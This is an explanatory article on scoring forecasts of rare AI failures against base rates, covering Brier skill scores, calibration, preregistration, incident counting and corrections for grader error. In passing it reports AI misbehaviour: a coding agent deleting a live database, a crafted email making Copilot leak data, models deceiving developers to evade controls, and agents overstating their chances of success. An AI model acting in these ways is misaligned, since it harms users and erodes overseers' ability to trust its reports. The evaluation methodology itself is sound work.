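# Scoring Forecasts of Rare AI Failures Against Base Rates

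## How a probability forecast is scored against a base rate

A probability forecast states how likely an event is, as a number between 0 and 1. The practice of checking these forecasts against what happened, called forecast verification, developed in meteorology, and most of its vocabulary still comes from there. AI evaluators have begun to need forecast verification too, because they and AI companies now publish forecasts of how often a model will fail or cause harm.

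Many of these failures are rare, which makes the forecasts hard to judge. If one agent run in a hundred goes wrong, someone who knows only that fact can forecast 1% before every run and be close to the actual outcome nearly every time. That 1% is the base rate, the proportion of cases in a stated population and period in which a failure occurs. A case is whatever unit can fail once, such as an assistant's turn in a conversation, an agent run or a calendar quarter. A forecast deserves credit for what it adds to the base rate, so the evaluator compares it with a baseline, or null model, which is a simple forecaster, usually one that gives the base rate for every case.

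### Three kinds of forecast

A *case forecast* gives the probability that one particular case fails. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents for the probability that a coding agent built on the same model would solve each of 100 programming tasks. The agents forecast success instead of failure, but this doesn't affect the scoring, because a 72% chance of success is a 28% chance of failure.

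A *rate forecast* gives the proportion of cases that will fail, without identifying which ones. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) forecast how often each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour would appear in ChatGPT's responses once a new model was in use.

An *at-least-one forecast* gives the probability that a failure happens at least once within a period. In May and June 2026, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a recurring survey, asked how likely it was that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. According to *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median AI expert gave 62%, the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record on earlier forecasting questions) 70%, and the general public 35%.

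Averaging a set of case forecasts gives a rate forecast. If cases fail independently at rate q, the chance of at least one failure in n cases is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. A failure that occurs in one response in 100,000 therefore has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 responses, and is close to certain to appear in a million. Because the same failure can be very rare per response and almost sure to happen at least once, a forecast that leaves out the number of cases is ambiguous.

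Case forecasts produce much more evidence than at-least-one forecasts. A thousand case forecasts give a thousand outcomes to score, but the 2050 question will resolve only once, and one outcome barely distinguishes a forecaster who said 62% from one who said 35%. The classical scoring tools therefore fit case forecasts best, and they fit at-least-one forecasts only when there are many periods to score, each counting as a case.

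### Why accuracy misleads

The obvious way to check forecasts is to count how many were right. Meteorologists learned what is wrong with that in 1884. In the spring of that year Sergeant John Park Finley of the US Army Signal Corps issued forecasts for 18 districts of the central and eastern United States, as a rule twice a day, stating whether conditions favoured tornadoes. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, pooled Finley's results into one table:

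| | Tornado occurred | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast "tornado" | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Forecast "no tornado" | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley was right on 2,708 (28 + 2,680) of 2,803 occasions, or 96.6%. But the geologist G. K. Gilbert soon pointed out that a forecaster who said "no tornado" every time would have been right on 98.2% of them. *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification* (Ebert and Milne, 2022) quotes a letter in *Science* that made the same complaint: "An ignoramus in tornado studies can predict no tornadoes for a whole season" and still be right 95% of the time.

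Finley did have skill, though. If he had issued his 100 warnings at random, about 1.8 of them (100 × 51/2,803) would have coincided with a tornado. He got 28, about fifteen times as many. Accuracy doesn't show this skill because the 2,680 correct forecasts of no tornado dominate the score. It also counts a missed tornado as no worse than a false alarm. Ebert and Milne think this second fault is especially troubling for severe events, because it encourages forecasters to predict "no" when a miss would do the most harm.

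Within six months Finley's critics had proposed three replacements, which gave 0.216 (Gilbert), 0.523 (the philosopher C. S. Peirce) and 0.142 (the mathematician M. H. Doolittle) on the same table. Peirce's score, the easiest to follow, is the share of tornadoes that Finley warned of, 28/51, minus the share of occasions without a tornado on which he raised a false alarm, 72/2,752. Ebert and Milne argue that it is the only adequate skill score for yes-or-no forecasts of rare, severe events. However, if an evaluator gives an agent run a 30% chance of failing, that forecast must be converted to a yes or no before Peirce's score can be applied, which discards most of the information in it.

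### The Brier score and propriety

Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau supplied the standard remedy in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). Write p for the forecast probability of failure and y for the outcome, 1 if the failure happened and 0 if it did not. The Brier score is the mean of (p − y)² over all cases. Lower is better, and a perfect forecaster scores 0. (Brier added up the squared errors for "rain" and for "no rain", so his version runs from 0 to 2 and is exactly twice the one in use today.)

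Brier's worry was that forecasters learn to play the system, putting down whatever suits the score instead of what they believe. With this score they have nothing to gain by it. Suppose a forecaster believes that a case will fail with probability q, and states p. With probability q the failure happens and costs (1 − p)². With probability 1 − q it does not, and the cost is p². The expected score is

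q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q − 2qp + p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The first term on the right does not depend on p, and the second is zero when p = q and positive otherwise. So the expected score is lowest only when the forecaster states the probability they believe. A score is proper if stating that probability is at least as good, in expectation, as stating any other, and strictly proper if it is better, as it is here. The log score, the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened, is also strictly proper.

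Some scores that look sensible reward forecasters for misreporting their beliefs. *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable* (Jolliffe and Stephenson, 2008) works through the linear score, which is the absolute difference between the forecast p and the outcome y. If a forecaster believes the probability of failure is q, the expected score is q + p(1 − 2q). Lower scores are better, and for any q below one half the expected score is lowest at p = 0. Someone who believes that a run has a 1% chance of failing expects a score of 0.0198 from forecasting 1% and 0.0100 from forecasting 0%. Averaging absolute errors would therefore reward forecasters for saying that rare failures never happen.

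### Skill against the base rate

The identity above also gives the baseline's score. Someone who states the base rate q for every case expects q(1 − q), the variance of the outcome. The Brier skill score (BSS) compares the two:

BSS = 1 − (forecast's Brier score) / (baseline's Brier score).

A Brier skill score (BSS) of 1 is perfect, 0 means the forecasts did no better than the baseline, and a negative score means they did worse. Brier's paper gives an example of ten rain forecasts, with rain on three of the ten occasions. The forecasts scored 0.19 on his scale, which doubles the usual Brier score. Forecasting a 30% chance of rain every time would have scored 0.42, so the forecasts had a BSS of 1 − 0.19/0.42, or 0.55. The doubling doesn't affect the BSS because it cancels in the ratio.

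A Brier score means very little unless it is divided by the score of a forecaster who always gives the base rate. In *Identifiability of Neologism Dynamics from Aggregate Corpus Counts* (2026), a paper on the spread of new words, a model that forecasts whether a word will turn up in a given community in a given year scores 0.067. The word turned up in 90.2% of cases, so always forecasting 90.2% would score 0.088. The model's BSS is therefore about 0.24, which is respectable, though less impressive than the raw score suggests.

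Rules of thumb mislead for the same reason. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), a benchmark built from prediction-market questions, describes a Brier score of 0.25 as random guessing. A forecaster who says 50% to everything does score 0.25, whatever happens. On the benchmark's questions, 42% of which resolved "yes", the base-rate forecaster scores 0.24, so 0.25 is close to the right baseline. But where one case in a hundred fails, the base-rate forecaster scores 0.0099, and a forecast scoring 0.05 looks five times better than guessing but is about five times worse than the baseline.

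The most common problem with a BSS concerns where its base rate comes from. If the base rate comes from earlier data, the denominator is fixed and the BSS stays proper. Evaluators often compute the base rate from the outcomes being scored instead. The denominator then varies with those outcomes, and Jolliffe and Stephenson show that in this case the BSS is proper only in the limit of large samples. The baseline also uses information about the outcomes that no real forecaster had when making predictions.

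Jolliffe and Stephenson's main result is a proof that no proper score that averages over cases can give the same expected score to all forecasters who cannot tell one case from another. With the Brier score, for example, a forecaster who always states probability p has an expected score of q(1 − q) + (p − q)², where q is the base rate, so the score depends on p. At a base rate of 1%, always forecasting 10% has an expected Brier skill score of −0.82, while always forecasting 1% has an expected skill score of 0. Beating a badly chosen constant therefore does not demonstrate skill, and Jolliffe and Stephenson suggest requiring a forecast to beat the best unskilled forecast.

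Finally, a score called a "Brier skill score" may use a baseline other than the base rate. *FutureSim* (2026), a test that replays world events to AI agents and asks them to forecast, sets zero at the score of an agent that abstains. An agent can therefore score well above zero and still score worse than a forecaster who knows the base rates.

### Calibration error and resolution

Two forecasters can have the same Brier score for quite different reasons, and the statistician Allan Murphy, the later historian of the Finley affair, showed in 1973 how to separate them. Siegert (2017), in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, gives a derivation that needs nothing beyond subtraction. Score three forecasts on the same cases:

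- the forecast as issued;
- a recalibrated forecast, which replaces each stated probability with the frequency at which failures actually followed it, so that if 10% of the cases marked "30%" failed, "30%" becomes "10%";
- the base rate q of those cases, stated every time.

Calibration error is the issued forecast's Brier score minus the recalibrated one's, the price of attaching the wrong numbers. Resolution is the base-rate forecast's score minus the recalibrated one's, the gain from sorting cases into groups that fail at different rates. The base-rate forecast's own score is the outcome variance, q(1 − q). Put together:

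Brier score = calibration error − resolution + q(1 − q).

When a forecast uses only a few distinct probabilities, the first two terms are easy to compute by hand. Calibration error is the average, over all cases, of the squared gap between the stated probability and the failure frequency among cases given that probability. Resolution is the average, over all cases, of the squared gap between that failure frequency and q. If nearly every stated probability is different, the analyst has to pool neighbouring values into bins, and the terms then no longer combine to give the exact Brier score.

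Dividing by the outcome variance, q(1 − q), gives BSS = (resolution − calibration error) / [q(1 − q)]. Baggio and Muzy (2026) use this form in *Forecasting rare exceedance events*, their study of extreme wind and rain. A forecast has positive skill only if its resolution, the gain from separating likely cases from unlikely ones, exceeds its calibration error, the loss from misstating their probabilities.

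Finley's table shows how much the second part affects the score. If "tornado" is read as 100% and "no tornado" as 0%, his Brier score is 95/2,803, or 0.034, against 0.018 for the base rate, which gives a BSS of −0.90. Tornadoes followed 28% of his warnings and 0.85% of his all-clears. Using those two numbers instead of 100% and 0% raises the BSS to 0.142. This exactly matches Doolittle's figure from 1884, because both calculations yield the squared correlation between warnings and tornadoes. Finley could tell dangerous days from safe ones, but his forecasts scored worse than the base rate because he worded them as certainties.

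### A thousand agent runs

An invented case puts the pieces together. An evaluator watches 1,000 agent runs, of which 10 fail. Beforehand, a forecaster gave 20 of the runs a 30% chance of failing, and 6 of those failed. The forecaster gave the other 980 a 0.4% chance, and 4 of those failed. The squared errors add up as follows:

- 6 failures at 30%: 6 × 0.7² = 2.940
- 14 successes at 30%: 14 × 0.3² = 1.260
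- 4 failures at 0.4%: 4 × 0.996² = 3.968
- 976 successes at 0.4%: 976 × 0.004² = 0.016

The total is 8.184, and dividing by 1,000 gives a Brier score of 0.0082. Stating 1% for every run would have scored 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. The BSS is 1 − 0.0082/0.0099, about 0.17. Here it is beside three other forecasters who faced the same runs, each with an outcome variance of 0.0099:

| Forecast | Brier score | Calibration error | Resolution | BSS |
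|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% for every run | 0.0100 | 0.0001 | 0 | −0.01 |
| 1% for every run | 0.0099 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% for 20 runs, 0.4% for 980 | 0.0082 | below 0.0001 | 0.0017 | 0.17 |
| 60% for the same 20 runs, 0.4% for 980 | 0.0100 | 0.0018 | 0.0017 | −0.01 |

The always-zero forecaster uses no information about any run, yet its score of 0.0100 is far better than the 0.25 earned by forecasting 50% every time. The raw scores in the table all lie within 0.002 of each other. Accuracy doesn't separate the first three forecasters either, because each is correct 99% of the time if a forecast above 50% counts as predicting failure.

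When failures are rare, a forecast with a modest BSS can still be very useful. The BSS here is 0.17, yet a reviewer who opened only the 20 flagged runs would find 6 of the 10 failures, while 20 runs picked at random would contain 0.2 on average. Those 20 runs also supply 98% of the resolution. The score is well below 1 mainly because most flagged runs succeed and 4 failures were not flagged.

The forecaster in the last row says 60% wherever the one in the row above says 30%, and is otherwise identical. It flags the same runs and catches the same failures, but its calibration error slightly exceeds its resolution, and its BSS falls to that of the forecaster who always says zero. An evaluator who learned from other runs that this forecaster's "60%" means 30% could recover the full 0.17. The same kind of correction would recover no skill from the forecaster who always says zero, because its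 forecasts don't distinguish between runs.

### Published scores without a baseline

The forecasts that Kaddour and colleagues collected are much like those in the last row, but worse. Their coding agents solved 35% of the tasks with GPT-5.2-Codex, 22% with Gemini 3 Pro and 27% with Claude Opus 4.5. Forecasting those rates for every task would give Brier scores of 0.23, 0.17 and 0.20, respectively. They tabulate six forecasting methods for each model, including asking before the work starts, asking afterwards and telling the forecaster to look for bugs. The best method for each model scored 0.31, 0.51 and 0.26, which gives a BSS of −0.36, −1.97 and −0.32. They report the raw Brier scores and base rates but not the BSS.

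Those base rates come from the same 100 tasks, so the baseline benefits from hindsight, but this hardly matters here. Kaddour and colleagues put frontier models' success on this benchmark at 23% to 44%. By the identity above, any constant forecast in that range would have scored 0.24 or better with all three models, ahead of every method they tried.

Most of the forecaster's poor score comes from calibration error. Asked after the work was done, the GPT-5.2-Codex forecaster gave an average 73% chance of success, but 35% of tasks succeeded. When Kaddour and colleagues fitted a simple curve to map its stated probabilities onto observed frequencies, the average gap between the two fell from 0.42 to 0.01. After this correction, the score depends on resolution, the ability to tell solved tasks from unsolved ones, and the forecaster had little of it. Given one solved task and one unsolved, it rated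 the solved one higher 58% of the time, with a confidence interval that includes the 50% expected by chance. A recalibrated version would probably have scored close to the baseline, with a BSS near zero.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) rate an AI agent's "predictability" as 1 minus the raw Brier score of its stated confidence. They intend their reliability metrics to be independent of how often the agent succeeds, but this one depends on it. An agent that solves 90% of its tasks and always claims to be certain of success gets a predictability of 0.90. An agent that solves half its tasks and always states 50% confidence gets 0.75, even though its confidence matches its success rate. Neither agent's confidence distinguishes the tasks it will solve from those it won't. Measured against their own base rates, the first agent has a BSS of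 −0.11 and the second has 0, which reverses their order.

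## Defining and counting failures before the forecasts are scored

Every score described so far assumes that the outcomes have already been classified. An evaluator first has to decide what counts as a failure, which cases to examine and who judges them, and each decision changes both the base rate and the forecast's score. An evaluator who makes these decisions after seeing the outcomes can make a forecast with no skill appear skillful.

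In the invented example of a thousand agent runs, the forecaster earned a BSS of 0.17, and four of the ten failures were among the 980 runs that they gave a 0.4% chance of failure. Suppose that in those four the agent deleted a file and then restored it. An evaluator who has already seen the forecasts might sincerely decide that a restored file is not a failure. The base rate would then fall from 1% to 0.6% and the BSS would rise to 0.29, although no forecast had changed.

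### What to register

The remedy is preregistration, which means writing the decisions down in a dated record before anyone sees the outcomes. Nine items belong in it.

| Item | What to write down | What goes wrong if the choice comes later |
|---|---|---|
| Failure definition | The rule, with rulings on borderline examples | Borderline cases drift to the side that suits the forecast |
| Case | A turn, a run, a conversation or some other unit | The evaluator can pick whichever unit gives the more flattering rate |
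| Eligible population | The products, users and traffic covered, and all exclusions | Awkward failures turn out to be "out of scope" |
| Time window | Start and end dates, and how long to wait for late reports | The window closes just before a burst of failures |
| Grader | The person, rule or model version, its instructions, and a plan for checking it | The evaluator can adjust the grader until its labels agree with the forecast |
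| Forecasts | The exact probabilities | Knowledge of the outcomes gets into the numbers |
| Baseline | The data and formula behind it | A weak opponent makes any forecast look skilful |
| Score | The formula, and how to average over kinds of failure | Scores often disagree about rare events, and the evaluator can report the kindest |
| Test | The statistic, the threshold and the number of comparisons | Repeated attempts produce a "significant" result by luck |

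If a forecast has no skill, there is still a 23% chance that at least one of five independent tests at the usual 5% threshold will appear to show skill.

An evaluator can correct a mistake in the plan if the record shows the old version, the new version and whether anyone had seen the outcomes before the change. Williams and colleagues kept such a record for their GPT-5.4 forecasts, including the corrections they made after seeing the results.

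### What counts as one failure

Existing definitions of an AI incident differ on whether harm must occur. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) compares several. The EU AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" requires realised harm. The AI Incident Database (AIID), a public collection built largely from news reports, also accepts near-harm. California's SB 53, which regulates frontier AI developers, includes some cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls, even if nobody is hurt. The same event could therefore resolve a question such as "Will company X have an AI incident next year?" as "yes" under one definition and "no" under another.

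The choice of what to count as a failure also changes the numbers. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 publicly disclosed events involving AI agents and marks whether a real party suffered a consequence. A coding agent that reportedly deleted a live database on the software platform Replit counts as realised harm. A crafted email that could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data counts as a demonstration, because nobody documented a harmed customer. Of all 487 records, 38% involve realised harm. Among generative systems in which the agent itself acted, the share is 24%, and it rises to 40% if the ten websites that supplied the most records are left out. These percentages are not failure rates, because they depend on which events people disclose. Researchers' demonstrations and responsibly disclosed vulnerabilities make up 285 of the records but only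 5 of the realised harms.

Sidhu and colleagues list as open problems whether to count a recurring failure as one incident or many, and how to count harm that one model causes to many people. Kumar and colleagues kept one record per event or campaign, regardless of how many victims it had or how many articles covered it. They merged 115 duplicates out of 602 candidates; without that step, their count would have been 24% higher.

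How to count failures depends on the purpose. If a faulty update makes a chatbot give 400 dangerous answers in one afternoon, a forecaster can count one incident or 400 failures among the day's responses. Either count can support a forecast, as long as the forecast, the baseline and the outcomes all use the same one. But 400 failures with a single cause are much weaker evidence about the underlying rate than 400 unrelated ones.

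### Reports, exposure and the share reported

For failures inside a fixed set of test runs, the denominator is known. For incidents and misuse in the world it usually isn't, and what people count is reports. The expected number of reports is a product:

reports = failure rate × exposure × share of failures reported.

Exposure is the amount of use, measured in whatever unit suits the system, such as miles, conversations or agent runs. If the failure rate stays the same while use triples and the share of failures reported doubles, reports rise sixfold.

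Epidemiologists have long faced the same difficulty with diseases that doctors report late or not at all. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests epidemiological methods on self-driving cars, one of the few areas of AI with good records. California requires companies that test these cars on public roads to report every collision within ten days and their total autonomous miles every year, so Abraham and colleagues could compare AIID entries, which depend on news coverage, with the mandatory reports.

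From January 2019 to February 2025, the correlation between monthly AIID incidents and monthly reported collisions was only 0.123. Allowing for delays of up to six months raised it to 0.199, which was not statistically significant. More than half of the months had no AIID incident, while every month had at least one reported collision. The base rate for "at least one incident this month" would therefore be below 50% if taken from the AIID, but 100% if taken from the official record. Self-driving incidents were also added to the AIID an average of 170 days after they happened, so an evaluator who stops counting on the last day of a quarter will miss many of them.

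Abraham and colleagues also divided AIID incidents by miles driven. Raw counts were flat and the rate per million miles drifted down, which they took as a sign that the incidents came from growing use rather than growing danger. The mismatch between the two records is a firmer result than this downward trend, which could easily be chance (p = 0.274) and still relies on news coverage for its incident counts.

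Even mandatory reporting can omit the denominator needed to calculate a failure rate. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded American research body, examined crash reports that self-driving companies filed with the federal regulator between 2021 and 2024. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), companies had to report crashes but not miles, and only Waymo voluntarily reported its driverless mileage, so IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo. For a meaningful comparison with human drivers, IIHS also had to exclude minor crashes, because people leave about half of all crashes unreported, while companies reported even scraped undercarriages. Of 736 crashes, IIHS judged that 22% were serious enough for an ordinary driver to report to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or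 1.3 per million, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same places.

Most AI products lack comparable records, and counts of their failures can be biased in either direction. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, combines AIID entries with company disclosures into an index of incidents. Public attention to AI increases the number of news reports, but each incident attracts less coverage as AI becomes routine. The paper judges that under-reporting dominates. Counts of misuse are also hard to interpret, because a company may ban more accounts when abuse increases or when detection improves. A company's own monitoring has gaps too. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative-AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

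*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) concludes that even a database that overcounts some incidents is probably a reasonable lower bound for most forms of harm. Turning that count into a base rate requires assumptions about the share of incidents reported and the number of runs. Suppose a company learns of 12 harmful agent actions in a quarter with 40 million agent runs. If it hears about half of all such actions, the rate is 0.6 per million runs. If it hears about one in twenty, the rate is 6 per million. An evaluator who can't narrow that range may do better to forecast the reported count itself, naming the database and the date on which to read it. The resulting score is a valid measure of skill at predicting reports.

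### Outcomes that leak into forecasts

Waiting for outcomes is slow, so evaluators often backtest by asking a forecaster about events that are already settled, as though the date were earlier. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways the questions can reveal the answers.

A forecasting question can reveal its answer by having been resolved early. Someone who is asked in 2025 whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to 100, and who knows the question has been resolved, can deduce that the answer is "no" without knowing that she died, since a "yes" could not have been settled before 2026. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one forecasting dataset, and at least 10% in another, revealed their answers this way.

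Backtests that include only resolved questions are especially misleading for rare failures. The question "Will an AI agent cause a fatal accident before 2035?" can resolve "yes" on any day but can't resolve "no" until 2035. If an evaluator writes 100 such questions and 5 of the events happen in the first year, the backtest contains only those five cases. The base rate is then 100%, and a forecaster who says "yes" to everything gets a perfect score. Paleka and colleagues recommend keeping only questions for which every possible answer could already have been verified.

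Questions written from news stories have a similar slant, because journalists report what happened more often than what didn't. In one such dataset, a weak classifier answered more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions correctly by using shortcuts in the questions. Questions about AI failures written from incident reports would have the same problem unless the evaluator also sampled occasions when nothing went wrong.

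Search tools can also leak information from after the date limit. Paleka and colleagues restricted a search to January–September 2024 and got a page dated January that mentioned a Nobel Peace Prize announced that October. Language models may also know about events after their stated training cutoff, so the model's release date is the safer limit. Registering forecasts before the events avoids all of these problems.

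Wrong resolutions are harder to avoid. Paleka and colleagues cite an error rate of 1% to 5% when an AI search system decides how questions turned out. Errors that small have little effect on scores for events that happen half the time, but they badly distort scores for rare events. Suppose a failure has a true probability of 0.1%, and 1% of all labels are flipped at random. The recorded failure rate is then 0.001 × 0.99 + 0.999 × 0.01, or about 1.1%. A forecaster who gives the true probability of 0.1% gets an expected log score of 0.077, where lower is better. A forecaster who says 1.1%, eleven times the true probability, gets a better score of 0.060.

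Paleka and colleagues prove a related result for forecasters whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If a share η of labels is flipped, a forecaster improves the expected log score by never going below 2η/(1 + 2η) or above 1 minus that value, because a proper score rewards honest forecasts of the recorded label, which may be wrong. With 2% of labels wrong, the lower limit is 3.8%, far above any sensible forecast for most AI failures.

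### How grader errors distort the rate

Random flipping treats both kinds of mistake alike. Real graders, which are now often language models, miss failures at one rate and raise false alarms at another. Sensitivity is the share of true failures that the grader flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of sound cases that it flags by mistake. A flag can arise in either way, so

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate).

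Suppose 10 of 100,000 chatbot responses are failures. A grader with 80% sensitivity flags 8 of them. If it also flags 50 in every 100,000 responses that are not failures, it counts 58 failures instead of 10. Of those 58, 50 are false alarms, even though the grader labels 99.95% of responses correctly.

Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) encountered this equation at Pinterest, where a language model labels samples of posts every day. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, they point out that false positives dominate when violations are rare. If sensitivity is 80%, missed failures can lower the observed rate by at most 20%, but false alarms can multiply it without limit. The two errors cancel when the true rate equals f/(1 − s + f), where s is sensitivity and f is the false-positive rate. For the grader above, that is about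 250 per 100,000. The grader overcounts failures when the true rate is lower than this and undercounts them when it is higher.

The same grader's errors can therefore barely change the measured failure rate in one setting and badly distort it in another. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), a security survey of add-on packages for AI agents, used a classifier with 82.5% sensitivity and a 5.8% false-positive rate. It flagged 26.1% of packages as vulnerable, and correcting for its errors gave 26.5%. The better explanation for this small difference is that missed vulnerabilities and false positives cancel when about 25% of packages are vulnerable, though the paper attributes it to the low false-positive rate. If only 1% of packages had been vulnerable, the same classifier would have flagged 6.6%.

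Low sensitivity makes a judge undercount failures. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an AI judge that caught about a fifth of the known kinds of defect in AI agents that handle transactions in long conversations. In one deployment, the judge had flagged nothing. When a judge misses this much, a measured failure rate of zero is little evidence that the agents were working properly.

### Skill at predicting the grader

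Grader errors can also change which forecaster scores better. Suppose two forecasters face the same 100,000 responses. Forecaster A understands the model's failures and picks out 100 responses that include all 10 of them. Forecaster B knows what the grader wrongly flags and picks out 200 harmless responses, perhaps crime fiction, that include all 50 false alarms. A forecasts a 10% chance of failure for each of the 100 responses, B forecasts 25% for each of the 200, and both forecast 0% for everything else.

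| Forecaster | BSS on the grader's labels | BSS on the true failures |
|---|---|---|
| A: 10% for the 100 responses with real failures | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| B: 25% for the 200 responses with false alarms | 0.22 | −1.25 |

B easily gets the better score on the grader's labels without having identified a single failure. This can happen without any cheating. If a developer runs the same grader on simulated conversations before release and on real ones afterwards, the grader's mistakes will affect both the forecast and the measured outcome, so the outcome will seem to confirm the forecast. Such a forecast may still be useful. Dobi and colleagues find that Pinterest's false positives are rarely innocent and tend to be close to violating the policy. But the forecast is then about borderline material, and the developer should state this when publishing it.

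### Correcting the observed rate

Solving the equation for the true rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate).

In the example, dividing (58 − 50) per 100,000 by 0.7995 recovers the 10 per 100,000. The denominator is Peirce's score from the Finley affair, applied to the grader. If it is zero, the grader flags failures and sound cases at the same rate, and *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* shows that no correction can then recover the true failure rate.

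With rare failures the weak point is the numerator, a small difference between two larger numbers. Here is what happens to the corrected rate when the evaluator is slightly wrong about the false positives:

| Assumed false positives per 100,000 | Corrected failures per 100,000 |
|---|---|
| 40 | 22.5 |
| 45 | 16.3 |
| 50 | 10.0 |
| 55 | 3.7 |
| 60 | −2.5 |

An error in the assumed sensitivity changes the estimate much less. Assuming 60% or 95% instead of 80% gives 13.3 or 8.4. Negative rates are a familiar problem in epidemiology. In *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, a letter about COVID-19 antibody surveys, Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020) complain that the formula often produces them and that its users treat the test's accuracy as known when it is only an estimate.

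Recent work on language models as judges takes that second complaint seriously. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) supplies a confidence interval for the corrected rate, along with a way of allocating human labels that shortens it. Dobi and colleagues give the variance in a form that shows where the uncertainty comes from:

variance of corrected rate ≈ [Var(observed) + t² Var(s) + (1 − t)² Var(f)] / (s − f)²,

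where t is the corrected rate. When failures are rare, t² is tiny and (1 − t)² is nearly 1, so uncertainty about sensitivity almost vanishes while uncertainty about the false-positive rate counts in full.

### How many cases people must read

That formula gives the number of sound cases people must check to estimate the false-positive rate directly. With 10,000 randomly chosen sound responses, the grader in the example would raise about 5 false alarms, and the corrected rate would have a standard error of 28 per 100,000, nearly three times the rate itself. With 100,000 responses, the standard error is still 9 per 100,000. Reducing it to 2.5, for an interval of roughly 10 ± 5 per 100,000, takes 1.25 million responses.

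Reading the flagged cases takes far less work. In a million responses the grader flags about 580, and a person who reads them all finds about 80 real failures. The rate of *caught* failures is therefore 8 per 100,000, give or take about 1, and calculating it doesn't require estimating the false-positive rate.

The unflagged cases still need an audit, because the grader misses failures too. Here it misses 2 in every 100,000 responses, so a reader would have to check about 150,000 randomly chosen unflagged responses to have a 95% chance of finding one. A smaller audit can still put an upper limit on the miss rate. If people read 30,000 randomly chosen unflagged responses and find no failures, they can say with 95% confidence that the grader misses fewer than 10 per 100,000. Since the grader catches 8 per 100,000, that would put the true rate between 8 and 18 per 100,000.

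Better sampling reduces the amount of reading needed. Dobi and colleagues give each post a risk score from another model, sample high-scoring posts more often, and weight each sampled post by the inverse of its chance of selection, so that the estimate still describes all posts. In production, this raised the share of violations in their samples by a factor of 6 to 11. An evaluator can choose unflagged responses for human audit in the same way, provided every response keeps some chance of selection; otherwise, failures that the risk model also misses will never be found. In their simulation, relying very heavily on the risk scores made the confidence interval 2.9 times wider than moderate use did, because a few heavily weighted posts dominated the estimate.

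As a rule of thumb, Dobi and colleagues correct a published figure once the false-positive rate exceeds about a tenth of the observed rate. In the example, it is 86% of the observed rate. The correction changes only the rate and doesn't identify which of the 58 flagged responses were real failures, so it would leave forecaster B's advantage unchanged, and scoring case forecasts still requires labels that people have checked.

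Finally, a grader checked on one model's outputs may have different error rates on another's. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had AI judges mark two models' answers to biology questions. For one judge, sensitivity minus false-positive rate was 0.38 on one model's answers and only 0.09 on the other's. Correcting both models' scores with a single set of human labels could make the better model appear worse, with high apparent confidence. Neither outcome was rare in that test, but the same danger applies to any baseline that uses the previous model's failure rate. If the new model phrases its refusals differently and the grader misreads them more often, the recorded failure rate will rise even if the model fails no more often. The human audit therefore has to cover both models, and the plan for it belongs in the registration, next to the grader's instructions.

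## Choosing the baseline a forecast has to beat

The registration also has to name the baseline, and the choice of baseline can affect the reported skill more than the forecasts do. One forecaster described below has a BSS of 0.46 against one baseline and 0.09 against another, on the same 426 cases.

Meteorologists measure a forecast's skill against a baseline. EUMeTrain's *Skill Scores*, a European training page, describes the usual baseline as a forecast that is already available and needs no effort or knowledge to prepare. CAWCR's *Forecast Verification*, an Australian guide, gives random chance and persistence (repeating the latest observation) as examples of unskilled forecasts. The other common choice is climatology, the long-run frequency of the event.

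A baseline may use only information that existed when the forecaster committed to a probability. This rule is easy to break without noticing. In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) examined a monitor that had made its forecasts after a fixed fraction of each agent run. Nobody watching a live run can tell when it has reached that fraction, because that depends on how long the run will last, so they moved the forecasts to a fixed number of turns.

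Within that rule, an evaluator can choose from a ladder of baselines, which use more information towards the bottom of this table:

| Baseline | When it is fair | What skill against it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Always zero | The practical alternative is to ignore the risk | The warnings are better than no warnings |
| Always 50% | No past cases exist, and "yes" and "no" seem equally likely | Very little if failures are rare |
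| One pooled rate | Past cases exist, and nothing visible separates risky cases from safe ones | The forecasts contain more than the overall frequency of failure |
| A rate for each failure type or setting | Visible groups have different base rates | The forecaster can tell cases apart within a group |
| Last period's rate | Somebody counted the same failures in the same way last time | The forecaster foresaw a change |
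| A small model on cheap features | There are enough past cases to fit one | The costly part of the forecast adds something |

### Always zero and always 50%

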